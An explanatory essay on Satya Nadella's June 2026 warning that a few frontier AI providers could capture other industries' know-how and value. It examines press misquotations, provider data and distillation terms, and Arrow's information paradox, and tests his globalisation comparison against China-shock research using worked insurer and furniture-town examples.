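# Satya Nadella's June 2026 warning that a few AI firms could hollow out industries

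## What did Satya Nadella say in June 2026?

In June 2026 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, warned that a handful of artificial intelligence (AI) models could absorb the expertise of other industries and keep the value it creates, and that the public would not accept the result. He made the argument in an essay on 14 June and returned to it a week later in an interview with Bradley Olson and Tina Li of *The Wall Street Journal*. He also advised companies to own what they learn from AI and to treat the model as a part they can replace.

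Nadella took over Microsoft in 2014. By then the company had missed the smartphone market, according to Fortune (2024), and was losing share in the personal-computer business that had made it famous. He moved it into cloud computing, the renting out of processing power and storage from large data centres over the internet, and then into AI through an early investment in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Javaid Sofi, writing in the University of Chicago's *ProMarket*, puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at about 27 per cent after a recapitalisation in October 2025.

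A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) make the leading ones. All three keep their models proprietary, so customers can pay to use them but cannot obtain a copy. Sellers usually charge for each token, a small unit of text (often part of a word) that the model reads or writes. Other developers offer open-weight models, whose parameters, the numbers a model acquires in training, are published so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. These models often cost a fraction of the price of proprietary ones, according to Nolan (2026) in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, and the most advanced of them come from Chinese companies.

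Microsoft has put billions into both OpenAI and Anthropic, sells access to their models and competes with them, though it has not been winning. At the start of June, Fortune's *Microsoft moves to remain AI's center of gravity* (2026) listed what had challenged the company's early lead: too little data-centre capacity, too much reliance on OpenAI, and an AI assistant, Copilot, that trailed its rivals.

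### The essay of 14 June

Nadella had been trying out the argument for about two weeks. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, held at Microsoft's annual developer conference, Build, he spoke of turning from "any one frontier model" towards a "frontier ecosystem" in which many organisations operate their own AI. Latent Space's *Satya Nadella* (2026) summarises a podcast from the same event, on which he added that customers must gain much more from Microsoft's platform than Microsoft does. On 2 June, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, published an article about building a "hill climbing machine", alongside seven new in-house models. Engineers use "hill climbing" to mean improving in small steps against a measured score, and Nadella adopted the phrase.

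The essay, *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*, appeared on X and on Nadella's personal website on Sunday 14 June. IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future Where 'A Few Models Eat Everything'* reported more than 28 million views on 16 June, and SmarterX's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Says Your AI Edge Is Humans Plus AI* reported more than 65 million by 23 June. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so these figures are weak evidence of how many people read the whole essay.

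Nadella begins with the future of the firm. He writes that earlier digital systems enhanced what people could do, while AI allows "a real cognitive loop between people and digital systems". He appears to mean that the software learns from people as well as serving them. The same loop creates the danger, because models can "continuously absorb the expertise of humans and organizations and commoditize it". To commoditise a product is to make it so interchangeable that its sellers compete mainly on price. For example, an insurer might have an advantage because its assessors are good at spotting doubtful claims. If a model learns that skill and its maker rents it to every insurer, the skill is as useful as before, but no insurer can charge extra for having it. Nadella writes that models can do this, but at that point he gives no example of a company to which it has happened.

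Nadella's answer starts from two kinds of asset. By human capital he means what a company's people know, whom they know, and how well they judge, invent and spot patterns. Token capital is the AI capability the company builds and owns. He argues that human capital becomes more valuable as token capital grows, because people set the goals and see connections across fields. Without people, he writes, "you have compute running in circles". The two should build on each other through what he calls a learning loop, the data, tests, training and corrections around a model that make a company's AI systems better with use. A company that owns its loop should be able to change the model without losing the expertise.

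Paul Roetzer, the founder of SmarterX, a company that surveys and teaches businesses about AI, wants Nadella's idea about human capital to win but thinks it leaves out that companies will need fewer people. As AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) improve, Roetzer expects one person to do the work of ten and eventually of a hundred. Both men could be right, because the judgment of the one who stays may be worth more than ever while nine colleagues lose their jobs. Nadella's own wording leaves room for this, since he allows that a company can offload "a task, or even a job", though never its learning. In SmarterX's 2026 survey of more than 2,100 professionals, 71 per cent thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates over the next three years and 13 per cent expected a net gain, though these expectations may prove wrong.

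Nadella turns to politics only after all this, in two short paragraphs that supplied most of the headlines. He writes that the last thing anyone wants is a world in which every company is "ceding value to a few models that eat everything they see". If a few models take all the value, he says, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it", and there is "no societal permission" for a future in which AI "hollows out entire industries". He compares this to the outsourcing of manufacturing in the first phase of globalisation.

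That sentence sets an extreme condition, that *all* the value goes to *only* a few models. An economy could fall well short of that and still alarm people. Nadella also does not say here who would refuse to tolerate it, which might be voters, regulators, or customers who take their business elsewhere. A prediction this loose is hard to prove wrong, because a modest new tax and the forced break-up of a company could both count as a refusal.

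The last claim is the one in the title. Nadella's priority is "building a frontier ecosystem, not just a frontier model", so that value "flows broadly across every company, every industry, and every country", as quoted in TechRadar's *'The last thing any of us want'* (2026). Such an ecosystem consists of many companies, each running its own AI systems on models it can swap. Nadella ties the idea to the ethos he grew up with, in which "platforms enable more value on top than is captured inside". The technology writer John Battelle, in Battelle Media's *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?*, identifies this as the "Gates Line", the principle that a true platform creates more value than it extracts.

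Nadella argues that models can absorb expertise, that value will collect in a few places if nothing stops this, and that the public will not stand for it. He concludes that only a frontier with an ecosystem is stable enough to last. This last step is the weakest. Even if the public did refuse an economy in which all the value goes to a few models, higher taxes on the winners or tougher competition law might satisfy it, and neither requires every company to build a learning loop. Sofi has a related complaint, that Nadella's definition of the danger "narrows the range of solutions" companies are likely to consider.

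### The *Wall Street Journal* interview

Nadella's essay mostly addressed companies that buy AI. In his interview with the *Journal*, published on 21–22 June, he turned to the companies that sell it, especially the way their leaders talk. He argued that they can't say "all white-collar jobs are gone" and "this could even be a weapon" and also say "we will use all the power to build data centers". Fox Business' *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race* carried the same remark.

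His objection is to the combination. A public that hears that AI will take its jobs and may be dangerous has little reason to give up electricity for it. (Electricity is the likeliest meaning of "power" here, given how much of it data centres use. The Next Web's *Microsoft's Nadella turns on the AI giants he helped build* made it a request for "limitless power to build as they please", which is a rather different charge.)

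Nadella could draw on recent statements by other AI executives. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that new AI systems could wipe out half of entry-level jobs by 2029. Sam Altman of OpenAI had also forecast significant job losses, though he had recently said he was "delighted" to have been wrong. Both had issued dire warnings about safety, and Anthropic was in a dispute with the White House over the release of a powerful new model.

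But the description fits Microsoft too. SmarterX noted in February that Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, had predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. The Next Web reported that Microsoft was also planning to spend $190 billion on data centres and capacity in 2026. Nadella did say "we" when he spoke of what the industry now had to do, so he may have been including Microsoft in his criticism.

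In the interview's other much-repeated line, Nadella predicted that the public would refuse to accept a handful of firms and their models "doing all of the learning for the world". Only those eight words are his; the reporters paraphrased the rest. The remark emphasizes learning, whereas the complaint in the essay was about value. Nadella connects the two because he thinks a company's character will lie in "the tacit knowledge that they contain", meaning know-how held by people and AI systems that was never written down. On this view, a company that leaves the learning to its supplier gives away what it could have charged for.

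Nadella criticised executives who treat AI as a way to cut costs by eliminating jobs. "No, how about we think about reorganizing the jobs?" he said. He argued that AI companies should provide a "recipe" for combining human capital with token capital, and acknowledged that following it would mean "a lot of change management" and "a lot of displacement". His alternative to mass job losses would therefore still involve some job losses, or at least upheaval, and he did not estimate the scale.

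In the rest of the conversation, Nadella described what he would like to see. Companies would use a range of models at different prices and levels of ability, "all hill-climbing inside of a machine you control", and would guard their intellectual property so that nobody could commoditise them. He thought there would be room for every company to thrive, and he predicted very successful new ones. On public trust, he said that "no amount of just narrative is going to do it" and that the industry would have to "do the hard work in earning the social permission", his term for the public acceptance an industry needs to keep expanding. He had written in the essay that this permission does not exist for one kind of future, but in the conversation he treated it as something the industry can still earn.

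### Nadella's words and other people's

Within days, The Next Web had merged the interview and the essay into a single angry speech that Nadella never gave. Its article opened with the interview and then presented several sentences from the essay, including the ones about the political economy and societal permission, as things he "said" or "added" in the interview.

One widely available quotation attributed to Nadella seems to have no source. On 22 June, Business Today's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella calls for an AI reset; Warns against OpenAI-Anthropic dominance* (2026) reported, without quotation marks, that Nadella had said one cannot hand the world's curiosity to a handful of companies and call it progress. Two days later, the Miami Herald's *Microsoft's CEO sends the AI industry a strong warning*, an article from the financial site TheStreet that credits Business Today, put the line in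 quotation marks. No such sentence appears in the *Journal*'s article.

News coverage also added the idea of "monopoly" to Nadella's words. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of few AI giants 'destroying entire industries'* (Sunil, 2026) refers to "AI monopolies" in its summary line, and its headline replaces Nadella's "hollows out" with "destroying" inside quotation marks. *Microsoft CEO warns AI's future can't be monopolized* (Okemwa, 2026) makes the same addition and presents "eating up the economy" as a quotation, though the phrase is not his. The *Journal*'s headline, "We Can't Let AI Giants Eat the Economy", reads like direct speech, but the article doesn't quote him saying anything similar.

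The substitution changes the claim. A monopoly is a market with one dominant seller, and competition authorities have ways of testing for it. Nadella was describing several firms competing hard with one another, and he was complaining about where the value ends up. Three sellers could together strip other industries of their know-how even while fighting over every customer, whereas a monopolist could, at least in principle, charge little and leave its customers most of the gain.

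The *Journal* reports that Nadella "didn't directly name" OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and commentators differed on whom he meant. Battelle Media called the essay a rebuke to companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, Sofi gave OpenAI and Google as examples, and Business Today described the interview as a "direct hit" at all three. Anthropic and OpenAI seem the likely targets of the interview, since their chief executives had made the best-known forecasts of lost jobs and danger. The essay is less pointed. Its warning is about models in general, and a company that took the advice seriously would want to be able to drop Microsoft's models as well.

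A Microsoft spokesman told the *Journal* that the company would keep nurturing its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic and that Nadella's push was not a "zero-sum game". The spokesman denied any wish to profit at the partners' expense, but not that Nadella was talking about them. The assurance was also in tension with the news that Microsoft was considering hosting a model from DeepSeek, a very cheap Chinese rival, which the *Journal* thought could take business from both partners. Waters (2026), in *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem*, described the essay's opening statement as "a warning, a pitch and a map of Microsoft's preferred future".

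Nadella returned to the theme in a July post, arguing that companies pay for AI twice, once for the tokens and again by handing over the knowledge that makes the models useful. Nolan reported that by then Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis firm Palantir, was making much the same complaint, and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, was calling OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly. In December Nadella published another essay, "The Two Frontiers of Intelligence", arguing that most companies do not need the world's smartest model. Hunt (2026), in *Microsoft's CEO thinks AI's future depends on a single outcome*, judged the argument strong, and also convenient for Microsoft, which offers Copilot.

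## How could a few AI models take value from other companies?

Nadella's June essay did not explain how value would get from an insurer, say, to the company that rents it a model. He supplied most of the explanation on 12 July in "The Reverse Information Paradox", his essay about paying for AI twice. Read alongside what other critics of the AI laboratories were saying that month, it describes a chain of four steps:

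1. A company's staff reveal what they know through the prompts they write, the tools they let AI agents use and the mistakes they correct.
2. The provider of the model learns from this.
3. The provider sells the improved model to everyone, including the company's competitors.
4. Once customers depend on the model, the provider raises its prices or enters the customers' own market.

The Stack, a technology news site, found much the same fear among AI users. But the last two steps can happen even if a provider learns nothing from its customers. A provider could learn underwriting from textbooks and retired underwriters, then sell the skill to every insurer, and a provider with no serious rivals could raise its prices regardless. Guarding a company's data, a large part of Nadella's advice, therefore blocks only one route to those steps.

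### Arrow's seller and Nadella's buyer

Nadella took his title from the economist Kenneth Arrow. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) concluded that competitive markets would put too little money into invention. One reason is that an invention is information, which is hard to sell. Suppose a chemist offers a manufacturer the formula for a paint that never fades. The manufacturer can't tell what the formula is worth without seeing it, and once he has seen it "he has in effect acquired it without cost". A patent helps because it lets the chemist show the formula and still charge for its use.

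Nadella argues that companies buying AI have to reveal their own knowledge to use it. An insurer that wants a model to judge whether to cover a warehouse must give it guidelines and examples of past decisions, and better answers require more information. Nadella calls the information that builds up through this use "exhaust". In the extracts from his essay quoted by PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, he puts most weight on "the corrections people make when the model is wrong". This emphasis seems right, because an underwriter who keeps telling a model to worry less about the roof and more about the wiring is revealing both a rule the insurer may never have written down and where the model falls short. Nadella writes that the buyer learns "very little about what the seller is learning in return".

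The parallel with Arrow is looser than the title implies. Arrow's seller has a problem before any sale because of the nature of information, while Nadella's buyer has one only if the seller keeps what it sees and learns from it. Companies already tell their lawyers and auditors a great deal without expecting them to sell it on. Arrow accepted that his paradox would be "no problem" if the seller could keep property rights in the use of the information. Likewise, an insurer whose contract really did stop the provider from learning from what it sees would pay for the service without also giving up its knowledge.

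Nadella wants something that would do for these buyers what patents do for inventors, and he thinks it "requires more than data protection". He does not say what legal form it would take. PPC Land pointed out that he does not estimate how much know-how companies are losing. He also cites no research that has tried to measure the loss.

Arrow doubted that anyone could keep useful knowledge secret for long. Using it productively is "bound to reveal it, at least in part", he wrote, and staff carry it with them when they change jobs. Rivals have always picked up each other's methods this way. It would be new for a single AI company to receive such leaks from thousands of customers at once.

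### What Karp alleged and what the providers promise

Alex Karp of Palantir made the accusation more bluntly than Nadella. He went on CNBC on 1 July to promote a partnership with Nvidia, and said that companies expected to get no value from the tokens they bought while the AI laboratories were "going to get my IP" (intellectual property). He said technical customers want to know that "they own the means of production". Nadella quoted this line eleven days later and added that the current regime "does precisely the transfer Karp and companies fear". According to Nolan, Palantir followed up with a nine-point manifesto on "AI sovereignty".

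Palantir sells software that lets companies use many different models while keeping their data to themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that its shares had been under pressure for a year because investors worried that businesses would replace Palantir with frontier models. Sridhar Ramaswamy of Snowflake and Aaron Levie of Box have given similar warnings. Snowflake stores and analyses companies' data and Box stores their documents, so both would gain if customers kept their knowledge in one place and brought in models from outside. The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* noted that Microsoft also sells products for each remedy on Nadella's list. It added that in 2024 about half the data chiefs in one survey had paused or limited their use of Microsoft's Copilot because of similar fears.

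Kahn (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp is wrong about the threat Anthropic and OpenAI*, found no evidence that the labs are taking customers' intellectual property in the way Karp suggested. According to Kahn, all the leading vendors have policies against training future models on business customers' prompts, outputs or data unless the customer opts in.

The contracts support this, at least on paper. Under Anthropic's terms for American schools, the customer owns the outputs and Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content from Services". Its general commercial terms included the same promise in 2025. OpenAI says it does not train on business data by default, and in 2025 Google and Microsoft promised not to train general-purpose models on cloud customers' data without permission. Most large companies use the models through a cloud service such as Microsoft's Azure or Amazon's Bedrock,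 and Kahn reports that OpenAI and Anthropic exclude this traffic even from their anonymised research into how people use AI.

The providers are stricter about customers learning from their models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In 2025 OpenAI's business terms barred customers from using outputs to develop competing models, Anthropic's barred them from using its services to train competing models, and Google had a similar rule for developers who build on Gemini. An insurer that uses Claude owns the answers it gets but can't use them to train a competing model. A small model that grades warehouse risks for the insurer's own staff hardly competes with Claude, though the word "competing" is open to interpretation.

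Nadella wants companies to have a clear right to train their own models on AI outputs. He calls it "ironic" that providers rely on fair use to train on public data and then restrict distillation, while reserving the right to learn from how customers use their products. But Microsoft itself added a broader ban to its consumer services agreement in 2023, which prohibits customers from using data from its AI services to improve any other AI service.

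Another dispute is over how long a provider may keep business data. From 9 June, companies that wanted Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had to let it store their prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic gave security as its reason. 新智元's *OpenAI官宣：你的数据一字不留！* (2026) explains that an attacker can send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through, and that each looks innocent until someone compares them.

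Customers were alarmed that data would be stored for a month, even though storing data is different from training on it. Microsoft temporarily barred its employees from using Fable 5 (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees*). On 19 August OpenAI previewed a way to run safety checks without keeping customer data, and a day later Anthropic said that the records could stay in the customer's cloud.

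The episode shows that companies doubt the promises will last. 李佳, in *AI数据隐私担忧升温，英伟达、Palantir等限制Anthropic模型使用*, relayed a report by The Information that customers had to apply for Anthropic's new storage option and that Anthropic kept the right to withdraw it. Palantir demanded an irrevocable guarantee and stopped offering Fable to its own customers. A large American utility gave up testing Fable on its core power infrastructure when Anthropic refused it such a guarantee, though it kept using Anthropic's products in finance and human resources. Unlike an inventor's patent, which lasts for a fixed term whatever the buyer later decides, a provider's data policy can change with the next model.

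### How know-how could still get out

AI providers can still acquire a company's know-how without breaking their promises, most directly through the exceptions to those promises. PPC Land reports that, in documentation for a tool that connects Claude to customer records held by HubSpot, a marketing-software company, Anthropic reserves the right to train on data when customers give feedback or join a training programme. An employee who rates an answer may not think of it as sharing data. Business terms also don't cover employees who paste confidential files into their personal accounts.

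Providers also collect metadata, information about how people use a product rather than what they type into it. 李佳 reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, has said the company uses some metadata to improve its models, including a model it applied to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Customers worry that this "de-identified" data still contains records of what their employees do on their computers. Metadata presumably wouldn't show how an insurer prices coverage for a warehouse, but it might show which jobs underwriters give to the model and which they redo themselves. That information could help a provider choose its next product.

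AI labs also learn about other industries through the engineers they send to help large customers install their models. These engineers return with "a deep understanding" of how banks, retailers and manufacturers operate, according to Semafor, which compares the practice to reconnaissance. Management consultants have long used what they learned from one client to advise the next, but unlike the labs, they seldom have a product they can improve with that knowledge and sell to the whole industry the following month.

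Some companies go further and become "design partners", testing unreleased models and showing the laboratory in detail how their businesses work. Kahn describes one case that may have gone badly for the partner. Anthropic was developing a design tool with Figma and Canva, which both make design software, and its chief product officer, Mike Krieger, sat on Figma's board. Figma withdrew, and Krieger left the board, after Figma found that the tool would compete with its products much more directly than it had understood. Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, reportedly said at a private event that Anthropic had been "not consistently candid". A clause against training on prompts would have made no difference, because Anthropic could have obtained whatever it learned from meetings.

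Other allegations are weaker. Jason Calacanis, an investor, claims that Anthropic used data from Cursor, a coding assistant built largely on Claude, to develop a rival, Claude Code. Calacanis was an early backer of Palantir, and Kahn notes that many people making such claims have invested in that company. Anthropic may not have needed Cursor's data anyway, because it would have seen from Cursor's bills alone how much programmers were willing to spend.

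The most serious objection to Nadella's account is that the laboratories may have little use for what customers reveal. Forgepoint Capital, a venture investor, argues that once a provider anonymises business usage data, as its contracts require, too little remains to learn from. The laboratories get better training material from vendors such as Mercor, which pay specialists to produce it. On this view, laboratories can use customer data mainly to check whether their changes work in practice.

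If Forgepoint is right, companies are losing less through their prompts than Nadella believes, but they still have reason to worry. A laboratory that wants to teach a model underwriting can hire fifty former underwriters. Their old employers can forbid them to pass on documents but can hardly stop them from using their skills. Insurers would then face the same model whether or not they had guarded their data.

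### Ten insurers

Nadella borrows an idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek and describes a company's intelligence as "the knowledge of time, place, and circumstance that no one else can hold". If no one else can hold this knowledge, a competitor can't rent it. For example, knowing that a factory's owner puts off repairs is useful only to the company that insures the factory. The skills at risk are general ones, such as judging a fire hazard from photographs and accounts. SiliconANGLE uses the phrase "data communism" to describe the result, where every company has access to the same intelligence.

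Where the money goes then depends heavily on how many companies sell the model. Suppose ten insurers each sell 100,000 policies a year. For nine of them, a policy costs $1,000, including an ordinary return for shareholders, and competition keeps the premium at $1,000. The tenth has better underwriters, who notice hazards and get customers to fix them before there is a loss, so its policies cost only $900. It has too few of these underwriters to take on more customers, so it also charges $1,000 and earns an extra $100 a policy, or $10 million a year. Then a model learns the skill and can save any insurer $100 a policy.

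With a single seller, the other nine insurers would pay up to $100 a policy for the model, because above that price their old methods would be cheaper. The seller therefore charges almost $100. Including the fee, the nine insurers' costs stay at about $1,000 a policy, so the premium stays there too. The seller collects about $90 million, and policyholders save nothing.

The insurer with the good underwriters still earns its $10 million, because its rivals' costs have not fallen. It loses that money only if it lets its underwriters go and rents the model too. The seller then collects the full $100 million.

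Now suppose five companies sell equally good models. They undercut each other to win customers, so the fee falls towards the cost of running the model, say $5 a policy. The nine insurers' costs drop to $905 a policy, and competition brings the premium down with them. Policyholders save $95 on each of a million policies. The sellers share $4.5 million, and the first insurer's extra profit shrinks to $500,000.

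| Who gains each year, in $ million | First insurer | Other nine insurers | Model sellers (fees) | Policyholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One seller | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| One seller, and the first insurer rents the model too | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Five competing sellers | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 95 |

Arrow worked out the general case of a single seller. If an invention cuts the cost of a product from *c* to *c′* in a competitive industry, the inventor can charge a royalty of up to *c* − *c′*, because companies can always keep using the old method. For a moderate saving, the inventor charges the full amount and takes the whole gain, while the price stays at *c*. If the saving is so large that a monopolist producing at the new cost would choose a price, *p′*, below *c*, the inventor earns more by letting the price fall to *p′* and selling to more people. The royalty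 is then *p′* − *c′*, and customers get part of the benefit. So if only one company sold a model that made insurance far cheaper to provide, policyholders would probably be better off, though the seller would still make very large profits.

Sellers make the least money when there are five of them, but the first insurer still does badly because its competitors have become as good as it is. The money goes to people who buy insurance. Nadella tends to treat this as the same misfortune as a few models taking all the value. That may well be true for the insurer's shareholders, but for the public the difference is $95 million a year in lower premiums.

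Lower premiums come with a drawback that Arrow also identified. Society benefits most from existing knowledge when everyone can use it free of charge, but then nobody has much reason to produce more. The first insurer presumably spent years training its underwriters because it expected to profit from them. If it expects a model to reproduce any new skill within months, it may not bother, and there will be less expertise to train the model on.

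The example also assumes that better underwriting lowers total costs, but some of it only shifts risky customers from one insurer to another. If the first insurer earned its $10 million by turning away customers whom its rivals then took on, giving all ten insurers the same skill would save nothing overall. Each would still have to rent the model to avoid being left with the customers the others refused, and policyholders as a group would end up paying the fees.

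The market for frontier models lies somewhere between one seller and five identical ones. Anthropic has taken a hard line on discounts once business customers use up the tokens they have bought, which has given OpenAI an opening to be more flexible, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*. A seller that can refuse discounts has some power over price, but a rival that wins business by offering them limits that power. Working out how much of the gain the sellers keep would require looking at their accounts.

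### Entering the customer's market

A provider that wants more than its fees can compete for its customers' customers. Kahn finds this part of Karp's warning the most far-fetched for ordinary companies. Boeing has little reason to fear that Anthropic will start making jumbo jets. An AI laboratory that wanted to sell insurance would need licences, capital reserves and people to handle claims, even if it were good at underwriting.

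Medicine may be different. Chamath Palihapitiya, another early investor in Palantir, has pointed out that Anthropic formed partnerships with Eli Lilly and other drug companies before announcing its own drug-development programme. Anthropic says the programme is a way to improve its tools for scientists. It is unclear whether the company would sell any drug it found or leave that to a partner.

Kahn's best example of AI companies using other people's work to compete with them is publishing. The companies trained their models on vast amounts of copyrighted text, and the models now answer questions that readers used to turn to newspapers for. But the companies took this text from published work, not from information that publishers revealed in prompts as customers. Nadella defends training on published work as "needed".

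That leaves companies that sell software. Anthropic has launched products for law firms and design firms, and Semafor expects the main losers to be the companies that already sell software to those firms, such as Harvey, which makes an AI assistant for lawyers. An AI lab needs no factory or licence to enter this business, and it already has the customers. Kahn includes Palantir among the companies at risk, and Microsoft, Snowflake and Box also sell software.

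## Does the comparison with globalisation hold?

In his June essay, Nadella compares AI with the first phase of globalisation, when "entire industrial economies were hollowed out by outsourcing". He adds that GDP "looked fine on the surface" but "the displacement was real", in a passage quoted by The American Bazaar. With AI, he argues, a few systems would take the returns and whole industries would find their knowledge "commoditized right out from underneath them", as quoted in The Tribune's *Building a frontier ecosystem over models essential for global economic value*.

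Nadella is mostly right about what globalisation did, although "entire industrial economies" is too strong. Chinese competition did lasting harm to many American towns, while the country as a whole probably gained a little. The comparison works less well as a forecast of what AI will do, because workers and their towns lost most from globalisation, whereas Nadella is chiefly worried about companies.

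### What Chinese imports did to American towns

Economists used to expect the losses from trade to spread thinly. They thought that if a furniture factory in North Carolina closed, its workers would move to other industries or cities until they were hardly worse off than similar workers in Houston or Miami. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, 2021) tested this expectation against the surge in Chinese manufactured exports that began in the early 1990s and sped up after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 3.1 per cent in 1991 to 17.6 per cent in 2015.

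They compared 722 commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work. For each zone they calculated:

exposure = 100 × Σ (industry's share of local jobs × growth in Chinese imports ÷ size of the industry's American market)

The sum covers all manufacturing industries. If a tenth of a zone's workers make furniture, and Chinese furniture imports grow by 30 per cent of the American market, furniture adds 3 percentage points to the zone's exposure.

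Imports can also rise for reasons unrelated to China, such as a change in what Americans want to buy. The three economists isolated China's effect by using its exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan. They also adjusted for how much manufacturing each zone had, so in effect they compared a furniture town with a town whose factories made something China did not yet export.

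*How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) puts the loss at 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, about a quarter of the total decline in those years. That is modest for a country the size of the United States, but the losses fell heavily on a limited number of places. The harm persisted after Chinese exports to America levelled off around 2010. In the 2021 study, exposed zones still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019. Few people had moved into other kinds of work, and 86 per cent of the lost factory employment showed up as a fall in the overall employment rate.

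*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), the latest research, uses Census Bureau records from 2000 to 2019 to follow individual workers as well as places. In exposed zones, new jobs in shops, clinics, schools and restaurants eventually outnumbered the lost factory jobs. Most of the new jobs went to people other than the former factory workers, disproportionately young adults, immigrants, women and graduates, and they tended to pay less. The population grew faster than the number of jobs, so the employment rate stayed low even as jobs came back.

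Most of the original factory workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired, but their earnings grew more slowly, and some stopped working altogether. The best-paid third had roughly caught up by 2019, while employment fell sharply among the lowest-paid third. Nadella complains that GDP hid the damage. In these towns, even the local job count would have hidden it, because the number of jobs had fully recovered by 2013.

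### A national gain and a local loss

Suppose a country has a million households, 20,000 of them in a town that makes furniture. Cheaper imports save every household $200 a year. The town's factories close, and 5,000 people lose jobs that paid $45,000. Of these, 3,000 find work in shops and care homes at $30,000, and the other 2,000 stop working.

| $ million a year | The town | Rest of the country | Whole country |
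|---|---|---|---|
| Savings on furniture | +4 | +196 | +200 |
| Lost wages | −135 | 0 | −135 |
| Total | −131 | +196 | +65 |

The average household in the country is $65 better off after allowing for prices, but the average household in the town is $6,550 worse off. Total output can likewise rise if firms elsewhere add more production than the town has lost, and GDP does not record where production happens.

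The rest of the country could compensate the town in full and still come out ahead, but in practice there was very little compensation. The main American programme for workers displaced by trade had a "vanishingly small" effect on incomes in exposed areas, according to Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock* (2021).

Whether the country as a whole gained, and by how much, is harder to establish. Comparing zones shows how much worse exposed ones did than sheltered ones, but both could have gained or both lost. Estimating the national effect requires a model of the whole economy. Two such models discussed by Autor and colleagues, from Caliendo and colleagues (2019) and Galle and colleagues (2020), put the average gain in real income at about 0.2 per cent. A third, from Adão and colleagues (2019), gives an average loss of 0.35 per cent, so even the small gain is uncertain. Hanson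 told Brookings that nothing in the trio's work challenges the idea that free trade raises GDP.

Caliendo and colleagues are also more optimistic about recovery. In their model, workers have largely finished moving to new regions and industries after 13 years, which is hard to reconcile with employment rates that were still low in 2019.

Lower prices are a better reason to think the damage was limited. Assuming a national gain of 0.22 per cent, Autor and colleagues calculate that average incomes fell in zones with about a third of the population. But Jaravel and Sager (2019) estimated much larger savings for consumers, with Chinese imports cutting prices by about 1.25 per cent. On that estimate, the zones where incomes fell hold only 6.3 per cent of the population.

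Other critics argue that automation would have closed the factories anyway. Autor and colleagues reply that the zones most exposed to automation were generally not the ones most exposed to China, and that technological change did not suddenly accelerate after 2001. This is good evidence against the claim that automation caused the losses they measured, though some of those factories might still have closed later.

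Experience in other countries also suggests that "entire industrial economies" is too broad. Researchers have found local losses from Chinese competition in Norway, Spain, France, Italy and Britain, among others. Germany and Switzerland lost fewer manufacturing jobs because they also sold much more to China. In Japan, areas whose industries faced large increases in Chinese imports gained jobs, because their factories could buy cheaper parts and export more.

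### How the exposed places voted

According to the 2025 essay by Autor and colleagues, voters in parts of the United States exposed to Chinese competition increasingly chose Republicans from the right of the party, often over moderate Democrats. Areas that faced more of this competition in Germany, France, Italy and other European countries also shifted to the right. The essay suggests that politics became more bitter because immigrants arrived just as older workers' prospects declined, though this effect is hard to separate from that of the job losses.

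This supports Nadella's belief that voters will not tolerate hollowed-out industries for the sake of good GDP figures, but it gives him less reason to expect them to choose a useful remedy. The tariffs of 2018 and 2019 raised prices and failed to bring the promised factory jobs. Even so, 80 per cent of Republican voters favoured tariffs in a 2019 poll, and people in the communities that tariffs protected became more likely to support Donald Trump in 2020. A backlash over AI could just as easily produce a popular policy that does not help anyone who lost a job. The backlash against globalisation also took years to build, and American companies went on importing from China throughout.

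### Factory work and know-how

Outsourcing moves production from one place to another, whereas a company keeps its know-how after someone else has learned it. If an AI model copies an insurer's skill, the insurer loses its advantage over competitors but is still operating. Its underwriters lose their jobs only if the insurer then decides it needs fewer of them.

It also matters whether a company buys a new product or competes with it. Aghion and colleagues (2021), as summarised by Autor and colleagues, separated Chinese imports that resembled a French firm's own products from those that resembled the parts it bought. Imports that competed with the firm's products predicted job losses, but cheaper parts did not. A rented AI model is more like a cheap part for an insurer, but it may be a direct competitor for a company that sells software to insurers. The French result therefore suggests that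 software companies have more to fear than insurers.

The winners may differ as well. Much of the gain from Chinese imports went to shoppers, and it was spread fairly evenly because rich and poor households spend about the same share of their budgets on imports. Nadella, by contrast, fears that a few AI systems will capture "all the economic returns". If AI followed the pattern of Chinese furniture, insurance would get cheaper and the sellers of models would keep rather little of the gain, as in the example with five competing sellers. The outcome Nadella fears requires much weaker competition between AI companies than there was between Chinese factories.

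Many of the companies that closed American plants also benefited from globalisation. Boehm and colleagues (2020) found that much of the fall in American manufacturing employment after 1990 took place at multinationals that were expanding abroad. This is a problem for Nadella's advice that companies protect themselves by owning what they learn from AI. An insurer could follow that advice, keep its expertise and profits, and still dismiss most of its underwriters. His remedy might then keep companies from being hollowed out but do nothing to prevent the job losses that made globalisation unpopular.

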